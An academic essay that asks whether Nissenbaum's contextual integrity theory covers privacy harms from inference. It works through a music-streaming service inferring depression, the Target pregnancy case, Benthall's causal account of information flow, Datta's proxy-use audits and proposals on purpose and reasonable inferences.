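The secret ballot looks like a real norm about who may know something. Nissenbaum's examples of informational norms include our assumption that government officials do not know how we voted. Suppose an election office records when each person signed in and when each ballot went into the machine, then matches the two lists to reconstruct every vote. The office already had both lists and tells nobody the result, but it would be very odd to say that it had respected the norm. This seems to be the best kind of case for her view, because such a norm is older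 than computers and plainly covers inference.

The formula cannot hold everywhere, since it would also condemn the doctor who works out a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. It has to apply only to some recipients, as norms in contextual integrity usually do. Whether it applies to music services is less clear, and Nissenbaum's argument is conditional. She predicts that people will feel uneasy when companies discover things about them, and takes the unease as a sign that a norm exists. Surveys can test this claim about what people expect.

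Her text isn't entirely consistent about what the norm covers. At one point she says that the evaluation concerns "subsequent data flows and uses", which would exclude an unused label. But in her closing recommendations she asks that companies answer for "steps up the data chain" that defy norms, and for thoughtless derivations that single people out. These recommendations are harder to reconcile with the strict reading than the earlier remark is with the broad one.

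Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, applies the 2004 version of the theory to language models and concludes that inference disrupts norms of both appropriateness and distribution. In the paper's example, a Reddit user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne. Talking about a commute is appropriate on Reddit, but the user did not expect to tell every capable reader where they lived. This supports Nissenbaum's point that the information type can change without the writer's knowledge. The example is less useful for deciding whether inference alone can breach norms, because the post was public and anyone who analysed it was a new recipient.

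### What Target did

The best-known example in this literature is the American retailer Target. Nissenbaum uses it to show how people react when a shop discovers an intimate fact. Customers may accept that Target keeps their purchase history and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. There is little evidence for much of what people remember about the case.

The main source on Target's pregnancy predictions is the New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), by Charles Duhigg. Andrew Pole, a statistician who joined Target in 2002, told Duhigg that two colleagues from marketing had asked him whether he could tell if a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". They wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before birth records became public and other retailers started sending offers. Target gave shoppers a code, the Guest ID, and linked it to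 their credit card and coupon purchases, surveys, refunds, calls to the help line and visits to the website. According to Harvard D3's *Target*, a second-hand account, Pole found about 25 products, including unscented lotion, vitamin supplements and washcloths, that pointed to pregnancy when bought together, and used them to build a "pregnancy score". Target later told Pole to stop talking to Duhigg.

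So there is good evidence that Target tried to do this, but the story about the teenager is less well supported. In it, a father complains at a store outside Minneapolis that his daughter, still at school, has received coupons for cribs and baby clothes, and later apologises because she turns out to be due in August. The story comes from an unnamed employee. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, recounts that Duhigg's article drew on a talk a Target statistician gave at an industry conference in 2010, and that a *Forbes* headline about the girl and her father set off the media storm. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) casts doubt on whether the incident happened, and adds that it would prove little if it had. Nothing in the story shows that the model chose the mailing, and coupons sent out at random would also have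 reached some pregnant teenagers. One correct prediction also doesn't show how many pregnant customers the model missed or how many others it wrongly picked out.

None of this weakens Nissenbaum's argument much, since the norm she has in mind would forbid attempting the inference, whether or not it succeeds. The marketers' own words support her, because they show that the marketers knew some customers would not want Target to know and treated this as an engineering problem.

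But the Target case doesn't isolate inference. Duhigg reports that Target could buy data about its customers' ethnicity, job history, reading habits and much else, though the company declined to say what it bought. Buying such data is a transfer. The father's discovery was also a transfer, like a flatmate seeing a subscriber's playlists. A clearer example would be a list of pregnant customers that Target computed only from their own shopping and did not share.

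### Which parameter changes

If existing norms cover the streaming service, we should be able to fill in the five parameters and identify which value is wrong. The table compares the ordinary flow, in which the subscriber plays a song, with the three disputed cases. It describes them as someone who accepts Nissenbaum's view would.

| Parameter | Playing a song | Case 2: label chooses advertisements | Case 3: label stored | Case 4: no label |
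|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | the subscriber | the subscriber | the subscriber | the subscriber |
| Sender | the subscriber | the subscriber, unknowingly | the subscriber, unknowingly | the subscriber, unknowingly |
| Recipient | the service, as music provider | the service, as seller of advertising | the service, in no settled capacity | the service, as music provider |
| Information type | listening history | mental health | mental health | listening history, or arguably mental health |
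| Transmission principle | supplied in order to hear music | derived without her knowledge | derived without her knowledge | derived without her knowledge |

Three values change in case 2, two or perhaps three in case 3, and one or two in case 4. The number of changes matters less than which of them would be a breach by itself. Suppose instead that the subscriber writes to the help desk to say that she is being treated for depression and would like fewer sad songs. The service now has information about her mental health, and nobody will object if it adjusts her recommendations. A change of information type is therefore not enough for a breach.

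Suppose the service then uses her message to choose advertisements. Most people would call this a betrayal, though she supplied the information herself and no outsider has learned it. The transmission principle was sound when she sent the message, but the company then used what she said in the wrong capacity.

Finally, suppose that she never writes and the service infers her depression from her listening, then quietly plays fewer sad songs. This differs from the first variation only in the transmission principle, because the service inferred the fact instead of learning it from her in confidence. It is also the hardest variation to judge, since some listeners would be grateful and others would feel watched.

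Nissenbaum's argument doesn't require "derived" to be a transmission principle, and it may not be one. The examples she gives, such as "with notice", "in confidence" and "coerced", are conditions on passing information, whereas "derived" describes how somebody came to have it. But the norm about sexual orientation contains an ordinary transmission principle, that the user must post the fact, and a platform that derived the fact has not met that condition.

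Case 4 also makes the information type hard to specify. Nissenbaum insists that norms apply to information under descriptions that people understand, like "diagnosis" or "address", and the numbers inside a recommender have no such description. She treats the related problem of raw signals, which she calls data primitives, as a difficulty for the theory itself. The claim to be applying an existing norm in case 4 is therefore weakest where the information has no label, because someone has to interpret the numbers as being about depression before any norm about depression can govern them.

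### Two capacities in one company

The second variation, with the help desk, again raises the possibility of a flow inside a single firm, from the firm as music provider to the firm as advertising seller. Nissenbaum writes that it matters that the recipient is a doctor "and not simply Person A", because people know what to expect from a doctor's function, training and obligations. If the same applies to companies, "no new party" describes the service's legal identity correctly but is false in the sense relevant to the theory.

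The strict view can point to a doctor who runs into her patient at a party. No information flows when she walks in, but it also matters that she does nothing with his diagnosis there. Suppose she also sells life insurance, deals with the same patient in that job, and quietly raises his premium because of what she learned as his doctor. No one else has learned anything new, but an insurer has used what the patient confided to a doctor. A good theory of medical confidentiality should account for this.

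Takeovers give another reason to identify recipients by capacity. Nissenbaum complains that a company can get round restrictions on the flow of data by buying whoever holds it, because the data then no longer has to pass between separate companies. If recipients were identified as legal persons, a forbidden flow between two companies would stop counting as a flow once they merged. Identifying them by capacity avoids this, because the fitness tracker and the insurer remain two recipients after the merger. Nissenbaum was inclined to solve the problem with a parameter for use, which suggests that she didn't think capacities would be enough.

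KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, describe the same move in current chatbots, many of which have a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. A user mentions a medical condition while asking for health advice, and the assistant later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. They call this contextual migration, and count it as a violation even if the user gave the information freely and had switched the memory on. In their longer example, a cancer survivor, X, is legally entitled in X's country not to declare the illness to an insurer. X talks to a chatbot about the fear of relapse and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The assistant's draft leaves the cancer out, but it brings up routine check-ups at a hospital and time away from work for health reasons. X submits the form, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher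 risk.

A strict theorist would say that submitting the form was plainly a transfer and that X was the sender. This is true, but by the time the draft appeared on the screen, what X had told the chatbot as a confidant had already reached it as a form-filler, with no one else involved. The example is less clear than it looks, because X had turned the memory on and could have read the draft. Someone who tells a friend about an illness and then asks the same friend to help with a form can hardly complain that the friend remembered.

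The main difficulty with the argument from capacities is deciding what counts as a separate capacity. If every new task gave a company a new capacity, every internal use of data would be a flow, and the argument would apply far too broadly. A sensible test is whether two roles belong to different contexts with different purposes. By this test, a company that recommends songs to a listener and compiles a yearly summary of her listening acts in one capacity, but it acts in a second when it sells her attention to advertisers. This fits Nissenbaum's view that purposes define a context.

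But the capacity argument also needs a test for when information passes from one capacity to the other, since companies have no physical boundary between them. With the insurance-selling doctor, the natural answer is that it passed when she used it to set a premium. If so, the argument applies to case 2 only because the label is used, and it starts to look like a use norm under another name. One could say instead that information reaches the advertising side as soon as its staff or software can open the file. On that test, a stored label might already be a breach if the advertising system can read it, but not if it is locked away. This test is better because it depends on a fact about the company that an auditor could check. It also makes the verdict on case 3 depend on whether the advertising side has access to the label, which the case does not specify.

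### The missing sender

Even with two capacities there has to be a sender, and the table lists the subscriber, "unknowingly". The objection is that this is a fiction, because she sent only songs. If a person can send information she does not have, about a condition she may not know she has, the word "sender" has lost its meaning.

One reply is that contextual integrity never required senders to intend anything. Nissenbaum treats a video camera in a public place as changing how information flows, though the people it films send nothing on purpose. The main reply comes from Sebastian Benthall, who has worked with Nissenbaum. His *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018) replaces the older definition of information flow, which requires a sender, with one that requires a cause.

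Benthall defines a situated information flow as a causal flow that has regular, law-like connections with other events because of its place in a larger structure of causes. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, Benthall calls these connections nomic associations. Dretske held that a message carries information about anything a suitably equipped observer could learn from it, and nomic associations make that learning possible. The causal part of the definition draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the use of Bayesian networks to model causes. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it.

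Benthall's illustration is a teacher, Alice, who tells each student privately how they ranked in a test. She tells Bob that he came second and Eve that she came first. Eve can now work out that Bob came second at best. Did information about Bob flow to Eve? No message about Bob went to her, and neither message caused the other, but both have the ranking as their cause. Benthall's answer is that "information flow" runs together two things, the causal path from the ranking to Eve and the association between her message and Bob's. The strength of an association has a standard measure, mutual information:

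$$I(X,Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If ten students took the test and every order was equally likely, Eve's rank carries $\log_2 10-\log_2 9\approx 0.15$ bits about Bob's. If Eve and Bob were the only two students, it carries one bit, because she then knows his rank.

For the music service the causes form a chain:

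$$\text{mood}\rightarrow\text{listening}\rightarrow\text{log}\rightarrow\text{label}\rightarrow\text{advertisement}$$

The subscriber's mood affects what she plays, the service logs what she plays, and the model computes its label from the log. This creates a causal path from her mood to the company, and the label is associated with her mood, if only weakly. On Benthall's definition, information about her mood has therefore flowed to the service. The missing sender is no longer a problem, because the flow starts from her state of mind and doesn't require her to report it.

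This solution has a cost. A theorem known as the data processing inequality implies that, in a chain like this one, the label can't carry more information about the mood than the log does:

$$I(\text{mood},\text{label})\le I(\text{mood},\text{log})$$

Any flow of information was complete by the time the log arrived, and the inference added nothing. Ziller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, placing the loss of privacy at the moment she pressed play.

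Benthall's *Situated Information Flow Theory* offers a way to count the inference as an information flow. It holds that the meaning of data is relative to a class of observers and their background knowledge. A company that has never studied the link between music and mood can learn nothing about the subscriber's mood from her log, but it can once it has trained a model on other people's questionnaires. The log therefore begins to inform the company about her health on the day the model is ready, and this is an event inside the company to which Nissenbaum's view can apply. It is an unusual flow, since no data about the subscriber moves that day. Benthall also concludes that restrictions on data transfers are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on information flow, which is a strong practical argument for the strict view.

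Nissenbaum and Benthall tried to make this enforceable with Datta and Michael Tschantz, in a project called origin privacy. Nissenbaum says its central concern was the ability to draw unexpected inferences, because rules based on the type of information might no longer protect people reliably. Benthall defines origin privacy as covering restrictions on information that depend on where it came from. American law already has some restrictions of this kind. The health privacy rules define psychotherapy notes by how they are produced, as a mental health professional's notes on a counselling session, kept apart from the rest of the record. Under the executive order on classified information, material derived from a secret document keeps the document's classification.

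A music service could adopt a similar rule, that it will use anything derived from the listening log only to choose songs. The rule would cover both the label and the unnamed numbers of case 4, so nobody would have to decide whether those numbers mean depression. An engineer could check it by looking for any causal path from the log to the advertisements. The check wouldn't catch everything, because the subscriber's mood may also affect how often she opens the app, and if the advertising system has that data, it can pick up traces of her mood without using the log. Benthall reproduces a known result that a designer cannot, in general, guarantee secrecy against observers who have background knowledge.

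Origin privacy also applies constraints on data to whatever is inferred from it. Nissenbaum accuses the industry of assuming that constraints carry over in this way, but the industry extends a loose permission to the inferred attribute, while an origin rule extends a tight restriction. The later paper *Adaptively Regulating Privacy as Contextual Integrity* proposes that regulators use the same causal networks, together with game theory, to model and audit information flows.

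### Shrewd guesses

If learning something by inference can breach a norm, people may be breaching norms all the time. For example, a friend might notice that a woman has stopped drinking wine and guess that she is pregnant. In Ruth Gavison's example, a party guest identifies a murderer by combining a priest's remark with one the man made himself. It would be absurd to say that the guest violated the murderer's privacy. Nissenbaum can't avoid this objection by treating computers as a different kind of reasoner, because she places the party guest, Sherlock Holmes and modern data analysis on the same scale.

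Some of these guesses breach no norms, because the norms differ by recipient. Friends may notice things about each other. The etiquette of early pregnancy, for example, forbids asking or telling others but has never forbidden noticing. The same norm can consistently let friends guess that someone is pregnant and forbid shops from setting out to discover it.

In the remaining cases, a departure from a norm can still be justified at Nissenbaum's evaluation step. In Gavison's story, the priest is mostly responsible for the departure, since he should have kept quiet about the confession even without giving a name. Priests who talk undermine the purpose of confession, whatever their listeners conclude. The listener is blameless because they did nothing to obtain the secret, and forbidding people to draw conclusions from what they hear at parties would greatly restrict freedom of thought.

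The streaming service does worse in case 2. Nissenbaum says of targeted advertising in general that profiles serve the advertising networks while arguably harming the people profiled. She adds that researchers have found discrimination by gender and race, and that there is growing evidence of damage to consumers' trust in online commerce, which is a purpose of the marketplace itself. Case 4 may well pass, since adjusting the next song serves the listener and is what a music service is for. The stored label harms nobody yet, but it also benefits nobody, so the service has nothing to set against the presumption in favour of the existing norm.

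Companies that claim a right to think are asking for the same freedom as the party guest. Nissenbaum responds with a proposal by Jane Yakowitz, a legal scholar who generally criticizes privacy restrictions on data but would punish researchers, even under criminal law, for re-identifying people in anonymized datasets. Re-identification can be pure inference by someone who lawfully holds the data and tells no one. By proposing to punish it, Yakowitz accepts that some conclusions are off limits even to people who could easily draw them.

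*SkillPrivus* uses a similar compromise in its audit of add-on skills for AI agents. Under this audit, deriving a sensitive attribute is a violation only when the information flow goes beyond what the skill's stated purpose or the conventions of its domain allow. A music service that announced in its terms that it looks for signs of depression would stay within its stated purpose but could still violate the conventions of its domain.

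The evaluation step does save the theory from absurdity, but it leaves the norms with much less to decide. Once the priest's listener and the music service have both departed from a norm, the choice between them depends on interests and purposes, which someone who had never heard of informational norms could weigh. The norm still determines who bears the burden of proof. Nissenbaum wants data processors to have to show that their computations meet people's expectations and do no harm, including to people whom a model gets wrong. Under the strict view, the subscriber would have to show that something went wrong.

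### Where no norm exists yet

These arguments assume that there is a norm to apply. Fields such as mobile health may be too new to have one, though Nissenbaum replies that her theory does no worse there than any other account that relies on social norms. Norms also belong to particular social spheres, and platforms now span several of them, so Benthall sees platforms as outside social norms more than in violation of them. This weakens the argument from capacities, which applies the norms of health or advertising to a company that is neither a clinic nor an ordinary advertiser.

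Most of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's essay disputes the idea that AI can infer everything from everything, partly by questioning how well such inferences work. In the normative part, however, they accept that inference remains a serious challenge and that contextual integrity does not at first seem to escape it, since appropriate flows may still "yield inappropriate data flows due to clever data or model driven inferences". They describe the product of an inference as a flow, which the strict view denies, but they do not argue that it is one.

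Engelmann and Nissenbaum propose that regulators use all five parameters instead of relying on the information type alone. Moving items from the "public" list to the "private" one, as happened with Social Security numbers, is a stopgap that will fail as models improve. The American health privacy rules already specify which recipients may have which kinds of information and what they may do with it. Researchers promise their subjects to handle data in certain ways, and the police must meet conditions before they gather evidence. Lawyers and teachers have professional obligations that cover whatever they learn, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum want businesses, platforms and apps to have obligations that likewise depend on the capacities in which they act. They add that a restriction is justified only if it serves the purposes of its context, so the aim is not to stop as many inferences as possible.

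These proposals describe what rules should require, without showing that existing norms already require it. In a footnote they concede that norms do not govern every possible flow, so whether some flows are appropriate may be indeterminate. In the next footnote, however, they add that a flow can be legitimate or illegitimate even where no norm has become established. An evaluator who finds no norm about a music company's guesses therefore can't call the streaming service's label a breach of one, but can still condemn it for serving advertisers at the listener's expense and giving people a reason to watch what they play.

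*What's Privacy Good for?* argues that contextual integrity cannot explain the privacy violations in data flows driven by AI predictions about people, and that a theory built on norms cannot object to a practice once it has become normal. The first objection overlooks the argument from sexual orientation, which may fail but does offer an explanation. The second is more worrying for the view that existing norms cover inference. If enough companies infer their customers' moods for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the norm against it will be gone. Nissenbaum's defence is that established norms must also pass the evaluation, so a practice doesn't become legitimate merely because everyone is used to it. But a theorist who relies on that defence can no longer say that the subscriber's complaint rests on a norm people already have.

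## The view that the theory needs rules on inference and use

Some people who think contextual norms are the right starting point also think Nissenbaum's five parameters are not enough. In their view, the parameters cover how information reaches a holder but not what the holder then does with it, so the theory needs further rules about use, inference or both.

### A parameter for use

Anupam Datta argues for a use parameter on the ground that American law often cites use as a factor, notably in the privacy rules for health and financial records. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded" that he might be right because of the takeover problem, in which an insurer gets a fitness tracker's records by buying the company that makes it. A rule that the records may be used only for coaching would still bind the new owner.

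This argument is about ownership, so it supports a rule on inference less than one might expect. The streaming service in case 2 did not buy another company. But a rule that listening history may be used only to choose songs would make case 2 a violation without anyone having to identify a sender. Nissenbaum's endorsement was also tentative, and her 2025 lecture still used five parameters.

### Data primitives

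Nissenbaum worries more about a different gap. She uses the term data primitives for the raw traces that devices record before anyone interprets them, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a reading from a motion sensor or a pair of GPS coordinates. She compares them to a mark in wet sand. Up close, a walker sees that it is a footprint, probably a man's. A skilled tracker might see that the man was limping, or recognize the print of an escaped prisoner. Each observer adds meaning to the same mark.

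A mouse click gains meaning in the same way, starting as a pulse that becomes a click, then a click on a particular website, then an order for shoes or a search for syphilis on a medical site. People have norms about searches for syphilis but not about pulses. Since contextual integrity needs information types that people understand, Nissenbaum concludes that the theory is "at a loss" over whether a flow of primitives respects privacy.

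This makes it hard for engineers to build privacy into a product. A maker of smart controls for large buildings told researchers that privacy could not be designed into its system, which handled only temperature, light and motion readings. But those readings can show where people are and, combined with a list of who works in which office, can identify them. The engineers must decide how much of this data to collect and keep, sometimes before anyone knows what it will reveal. People also judge flows of location data more sharply when a question mentions a hospital or a shopping mall than when it mentions coordinates, although coordinates are more precise. An app can respect a user's refusal to share coordinates and still work out by other means that she is in a hospital.

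Nissenbaum argues that theories defining privacy as secrecy or control do not avoid the problem, even though they can cover any data. Nobody defends an absolute right over all data, she says, so these theories must also explain why some data deserve protection, and the explanation has to mention what the data mean. She once thought case-by-case scrutiny of flows would be enough, but by 2019 she thought the scale of data collection had overwhelmed it.

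A use norm can help here because it can apply to data that nobody has interpreted. An engineer can follow the rule "Use these sensor readings only to run the lights" without knowing what else the readings might reveal. Like an origin rule, it would also cover the unnamed numbers in case 4. But anyone who defends the restriction still has to say what someone could learn from the readings, so a use norm makes primitives easier to regulate but doesn't give them meaning.

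### Use actions in the privacy logic

In the privacy logic that Datta and colleagues described in 2011, a log can record that someone used information as well as that someone sent it. They needed this because American health rules regulate both. For example, a hospital must get a patient's authorization for "any use or disclosure" of psychotherapy notes, with an exception when the therapist who wrote them uses them for treatment.

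A use norm for health information, in the style of their rule about sending it, could look like this:

$$\forall p,q,t,u,\tau.\ \ \mathrm{use}(p,q,t,u,\tau)\wedge \mathrm{attr\_in}(t,\mathrm{phi})\ \supset$$
$$u=\mathrm{treatment}\ \vee\ \exists \tau'.\,\big(\tau'<\tau\wedge \mathrm{consents}(q,\mathrm{useaction}(p,t,u),\tau')\big)$$

In English, if $p$ uses health attribute $t$ of person $q$ for purpose $u$ at time $\tau$, then the purpose must be treatment or $q$ must have consented beforehand. In case 2 the service uses the label "probably depressed" to choose advertisements without consent, so the formula is false. The earlier rule, which began "if someone sends", was true in that case. In case 3 no one uses the label, so the formula is true.

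A computer cannot check such a rule on its own, because logs rarely record why someone did something. Datta and colleagues therefore allow each statement to be true, false or unknown. Their audit program checks what it can and passes a human auditor the remaining conditions, such as whether the purpose was treatment.

The bigger weakness is that the rule applies only to attributes someone has identified as health information. If the service calls its label "segment 14", or skips the label and bases its advertisements directly on late-night listening, the log shows no use of health information.

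### Proxy use

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) try to close this loophole. They accept that nobody can prevent a company with rich data and background knowledge from being able to make inferences, and conclude that norms against such flows are unenforceable. They propose the more modest requirement that a system "simulate ignorance" of protected information. A shop meets it if its software could infer pregnancy but doesn't, or if the inference never affects a decision.

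Their definition looks inside the program that makes the decision. It splits a program $p$ into an intermediate computation $p_1$, with result $X$, and the rest of the program $p_2$, which takes $X$ as an input. The intermediate computation counts as a proxy for a protected attribute $Z$ if the two predict each other well. The measure is

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X|Z)+H(Z|X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the total uncertainty about the pair. The value is 0 if $X$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 if each fixes the other. The proxy must also make a difference to the outcome:

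$$\iota(p_1,p_2)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Pr\big(p_2(x,p_1(x))\neq p_2(x,p_1(x'))\big)$$

Influence is how often the decision changes when a random person's intermediate result is replaced with that of another random person. A program has $(\epsilon,\delta)$-proxy use of $Z$ if it can be split so that the intermediate result has an association with $Z$ of at least $\epsilon$ and an influence on the decision of at least $\delta$.

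Prediction has to work in both directions. A full shopping history may predict pregnancy, but pregnancy does not predict a full shopping history. If one direction were enough, the whole history would be a proxy for pregnancy, and nearly every program that used the history would be in breach.

Looking inside the program also reveals inferences that have been deliberately disguised. Suppose a shop sends baby advertisements to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy, and also to other customers who never look at advertisements. Someone who saw only the mailing list might find no link with pregnancy, but the program would still contain a step that picks out pregnant customers and acts on the result.

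Datta and colleagues also prove that they had to examine the program itself to define proxy use. They list four properties that a definition ought to have. Using the attribute itself should count, and so should replacing it with a perfect predictor. Adding an input that the program ignores should change nothing, and inputs that are independent of the attribute should never count. No definition based only on which inputs produce which outputs can have all four, because the effects of a proxy can cancel out when two steps merge into one. The drawback of examining the program is that two programs with identical behaviour can be judged differently.

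### A worked example

Suppose the streaming service has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 200 are depressed. Its advertising program shows ads for a shopping app to anyone under 40 who played at least 20 songs after midnight last month and repeated one of them at least five times. Everyone else sees ads for concert tickets. Let $X$ be the result of the test for late and repeated listening. Of the 200 subscribers who pass this test, 160 are depressed.

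The total uncertainty $H(X,Z)$ is then about 1.095 bits, and each conditional term is about 0.374, so the association is $1-0.747/1.095\approx 0.32$. Two random subscribers get different test results with probability $2\times 0.2\times 0.8=0.32$. If half the subscribers are under 40 and age is independent of the test result, the difference changes the advertisement half the time, so the influence is 0.16. Both values exceed the thresholds of 0.1 that Datta and colleagues set in one of their experiments. By that standard the service uses depression to choose advertisements, although its program contains no reference to depression.

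That test is far more accurate than the evidence on music and mood supports. The table compares it with a test about as weak as the 0.16 correlation that Surana and colleagues found among Last.fm users.

| | Accurate test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers it picks out | 200 | 200 |
| Depressed people among them | 160 | 66 |
| Association with depression | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Influence on the advertisement | 0.16 | 0.16 |
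| Proxy use at thresholds of 0.1 | yes | no |

The weak test determines which advertisement a subscriber sees just as often, but the definition allows it because it predicts depression so poorly. That result fits the idea of simulated ignorance, since a program with almost no information about depression has little ignorance to simulate. But it would not reassure a subscriber whom the company has labeled "probably depressed" and treats accordingly. To protect her, the auditor would have to list the company's label as a protected attribute, alongside depression itself.

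When the procedure finds proxy use, it passes the suspect step to what Datta and colleagues call a normative judgment oracle, in practice probably a company's privacy compliance team. If the oracle finds the use inappropriate, a repair algorithm tries replacing the whole step, and each part of it, with a constant. It then chooses the most accurate version that brings the association or the influence below its threshold. In the example it could replace the test with "false". Everyone would then see concert tickets, and 100 of the 1,000 advertisements would change. The service would keep the listening history and could still draw the inference.

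Datta and colleagues tried the procedure on a model that predicts income from census data on about 48,000 American adults, with marital status as the protected attribute. The model relied on a field for relationship status, which nearly duplicates marital status. After they removed that field, the retrained model used a new proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses. Deleting sensitive columns is therefore a poor safeguard. The repair algorithm removed the new proxy while leaving most of the model unchanged.

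Finding proxies can be done mathematically, but the oracle's work of judging them is harder to automate because it requires a person who knows the norms of the context. Datta and colleagues thought it acceptable for a model to use short study time, a proxy for drinking, to predict which students' grades would suffer, because study time plainly bears on grades. They were more troubled by a model for contraceptive advertising that used a woman's level of education, which turned out to be a proxy for her religion.

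### Stored labels and hidden numbers

Under the definition, the stored label in case 3 has zero influence because nothing depends on it, so the service is still simulating ignorance. This holds only if the program's output is the decision it makes. An auditor who treated the database entry as an output would find that the label influences it completely, and every stored label would be a proxy use. Datta and colleagues write about decisions, so they appear to intend the first reading, but the formula doesn't specify what counts as an output.

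Case 4 is different, because the subscriber's probable depression affects which song comes next. The definition does not require a recorded label, and Datta and colleagues stress that the worry about Target would remain even if the company had never explicitly inferred pregnancy. So a recommender could in principle breach a use norm without anyone naming depression. An oracle might well approve this use, though, since a recommender is meant to choose songs that suit the listener.

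In practice the procedure would probably miss it. The procedure works for linear models, rule lists, decision trees and random forests, but a deep neural network would have too many possible splits to list. It can also miss an attribute that many weak signals carry together. For example, Escobedo and colleagues found traces of gender in a music recommender, but they needed a second network, separate from the recommender, to read them. The recommender itself need not compute gender at any step. Even the second network's guess would have an association with gender of only about 0.04, if the groups were equal in size and the errors fell evenly.

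Auditing is also limited in practice because the auditor needs the program's code, the cooperation of an honest company, and data on the protected attribute. A music service does not hold its subscribers' diagnoses, so an auditor would first have to infer who is depressed. Datta and colleagues accept this, arguing that an inference made to prevent misuse has a different and justified purpose. The defence is reasonable, but it means that whether an inference is permissible depends on its purpose, which goes further than a rule about decisions.

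### Purpose as an explicit parameter

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, propose adding purpose to the five parameters of contextual integrity. They argue that the theory includes purpose only implicitly, within the transmission principle, which makes it hard to notice when a holder puts information to a new use in the same context. Kirsten Martin has worked with Nissenbaum on surveys of privacy norms.

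Their example is Foodinho, a food-delivery company. A customer rates a delivery and the company uses the rating to evaluate its service, which is an ordinary marketplace exchange. The company then uses the same rating to evaluate the rider as a worker. The sender, information and recipient are the same, but the purpose now belongs to the labour market. Roemmich and colleagues call the second flow ambiguous and assess it further using a standard drawn from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires. They hold that a flow is permissible only if it suits its context and leaves people above a minimum threshold of dignity. For the riders, this means telling them about the profile and giving them a way to contest it.

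Identifying recipients by capacity might have caught the same shift, since Foodinho acts first as a delivery service and then as an employer. But an explicit purpose is easier to check, because nobody has to decide how many capacities one company has. It also handles the stored label better than a use parameter does. An unused label breaks no rule about use, but a company that must state a purpose for everything it derives cannot state one for a label that serves none.

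### Auditing what software derives

*SkillPrivus* (November 2026) tests for inference directly. It examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI assistant, before anyone installs them. A language model breaks each skill into "data moves" of five kinds (read, infer, save, send and delete). It describes each move with Nissenbaum's five parameters and five additions: whether the move creates a new sensitive attribute, the domain of life, the sensitivity of the data, how exposed their destination is and whether the skill asks for consent. It then applies the test of stated purpose and domain conventions described earlier.

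The audit covered 563 public skills that handle personal data and flagged at least one move in 307 of them. It flagged 2,144 of 22,158 moves, but only 3.2% of the flagged moves, about 69, were flagged because of an unwarranted derivation. Most of the flagged moves involved more data than the purpose called for, or an unexpected recipient. One flagged inference came from a skill that answers questions about the user's browsing history and also works out what type of device she has. Nothing leaves her machine, so this is a breach by inference alone, though a fairly trivial one.

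These figures are weak evidence about social norms. Three doctoral students labelled 311 of the moves, and the audit's labels matched theirs 83.2% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. But most moves were plainly acceptable, which makes agreement easy, and the measure of agreement that corrects for chance was only 0.35. *SkillPrivus* also acknowledges that it approximates each norm from the skill's description and a model's judgment instead of finding out what people expect. The audit does show that a working tool can treat "infer" as its own category while keeping the five parameters intact.

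The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and proposes duties for companies that deploy agents. In its example of the loan agent that infers a borrower's sex, the lender must know what its agent infers, which means governing the agent's written reasoning as a record. The lender must also prevent inferences that serve no purpose, for instance by removing the fields they come from. If the agent remembers an inference, the borrower must be able to have it corrected or erased. This last duty covers case 3 because it applies to a stored inference whether or not anyone has acted on it.

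The book illustrates an audit with an invented log of 6,000 accounts in which the agent's guess at sex is 85% accurate. Among borrowers with equal risk, the agent proposed freezing or collecting on an account 6 percentage points more often when it took the borrower to be a woman. The audit therefore examines the agent's guesses as well as the borrowers' actual sex. It also counts 314 borrowers whom the agent labelled wrongly and then proposed to act against. The weak music test needed this check, which protects people from the guess even when the guess is poor. The check works only if the agent writes its guess down. The book concedes that a model may act on an attribute it never names and that current tests for this are "probes, not proofs", so Case 4 remains out of the audit's reach.

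### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, approach the problem from data protection law. They worry about the same kind of example, including inferring susceptibility to depression from social media data. They would make companies give reasons for an inference, rather than ask whether it is a flow or a use.

The company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable. The streaming service in case 2 would struggle to meet these requirements, because subscribers do not expect their songs to serve as medical evidence, advertising is a poor reason to look for depression, and musical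 preference does not reliably indicate it. The inference in case 3 would also fail, because it has no purpose to which it could be relevant.

Even with an accurate method, the company would still have to justify its data and its purpose, so the proposal is stricter than the proxy-use test on weak guesses and just as strict on good ones. Its weak point is again case 4, where the company may not know that there is an inference to justify. The proposal also does not define what counts as acceptable. Contextual integrity could supply a standard based on what people expect of a music service and what such a service is for.

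### Whether a theory of use is still a theory of flow

People who hold the strict view have a good objection to this. If misuse of information also counts as a violation, a theory about flow covers much that nobody would call a privacy matter. An employer who can see that an applicant is a woman, and rejects her for it, has misused a fact about her, but the wrong is discrimination, and calling it a privacy violation adds nothing. A doctor who reads a chart carelessly and prescribes the wrong drug has used health information badly without invading anyone's privacy.

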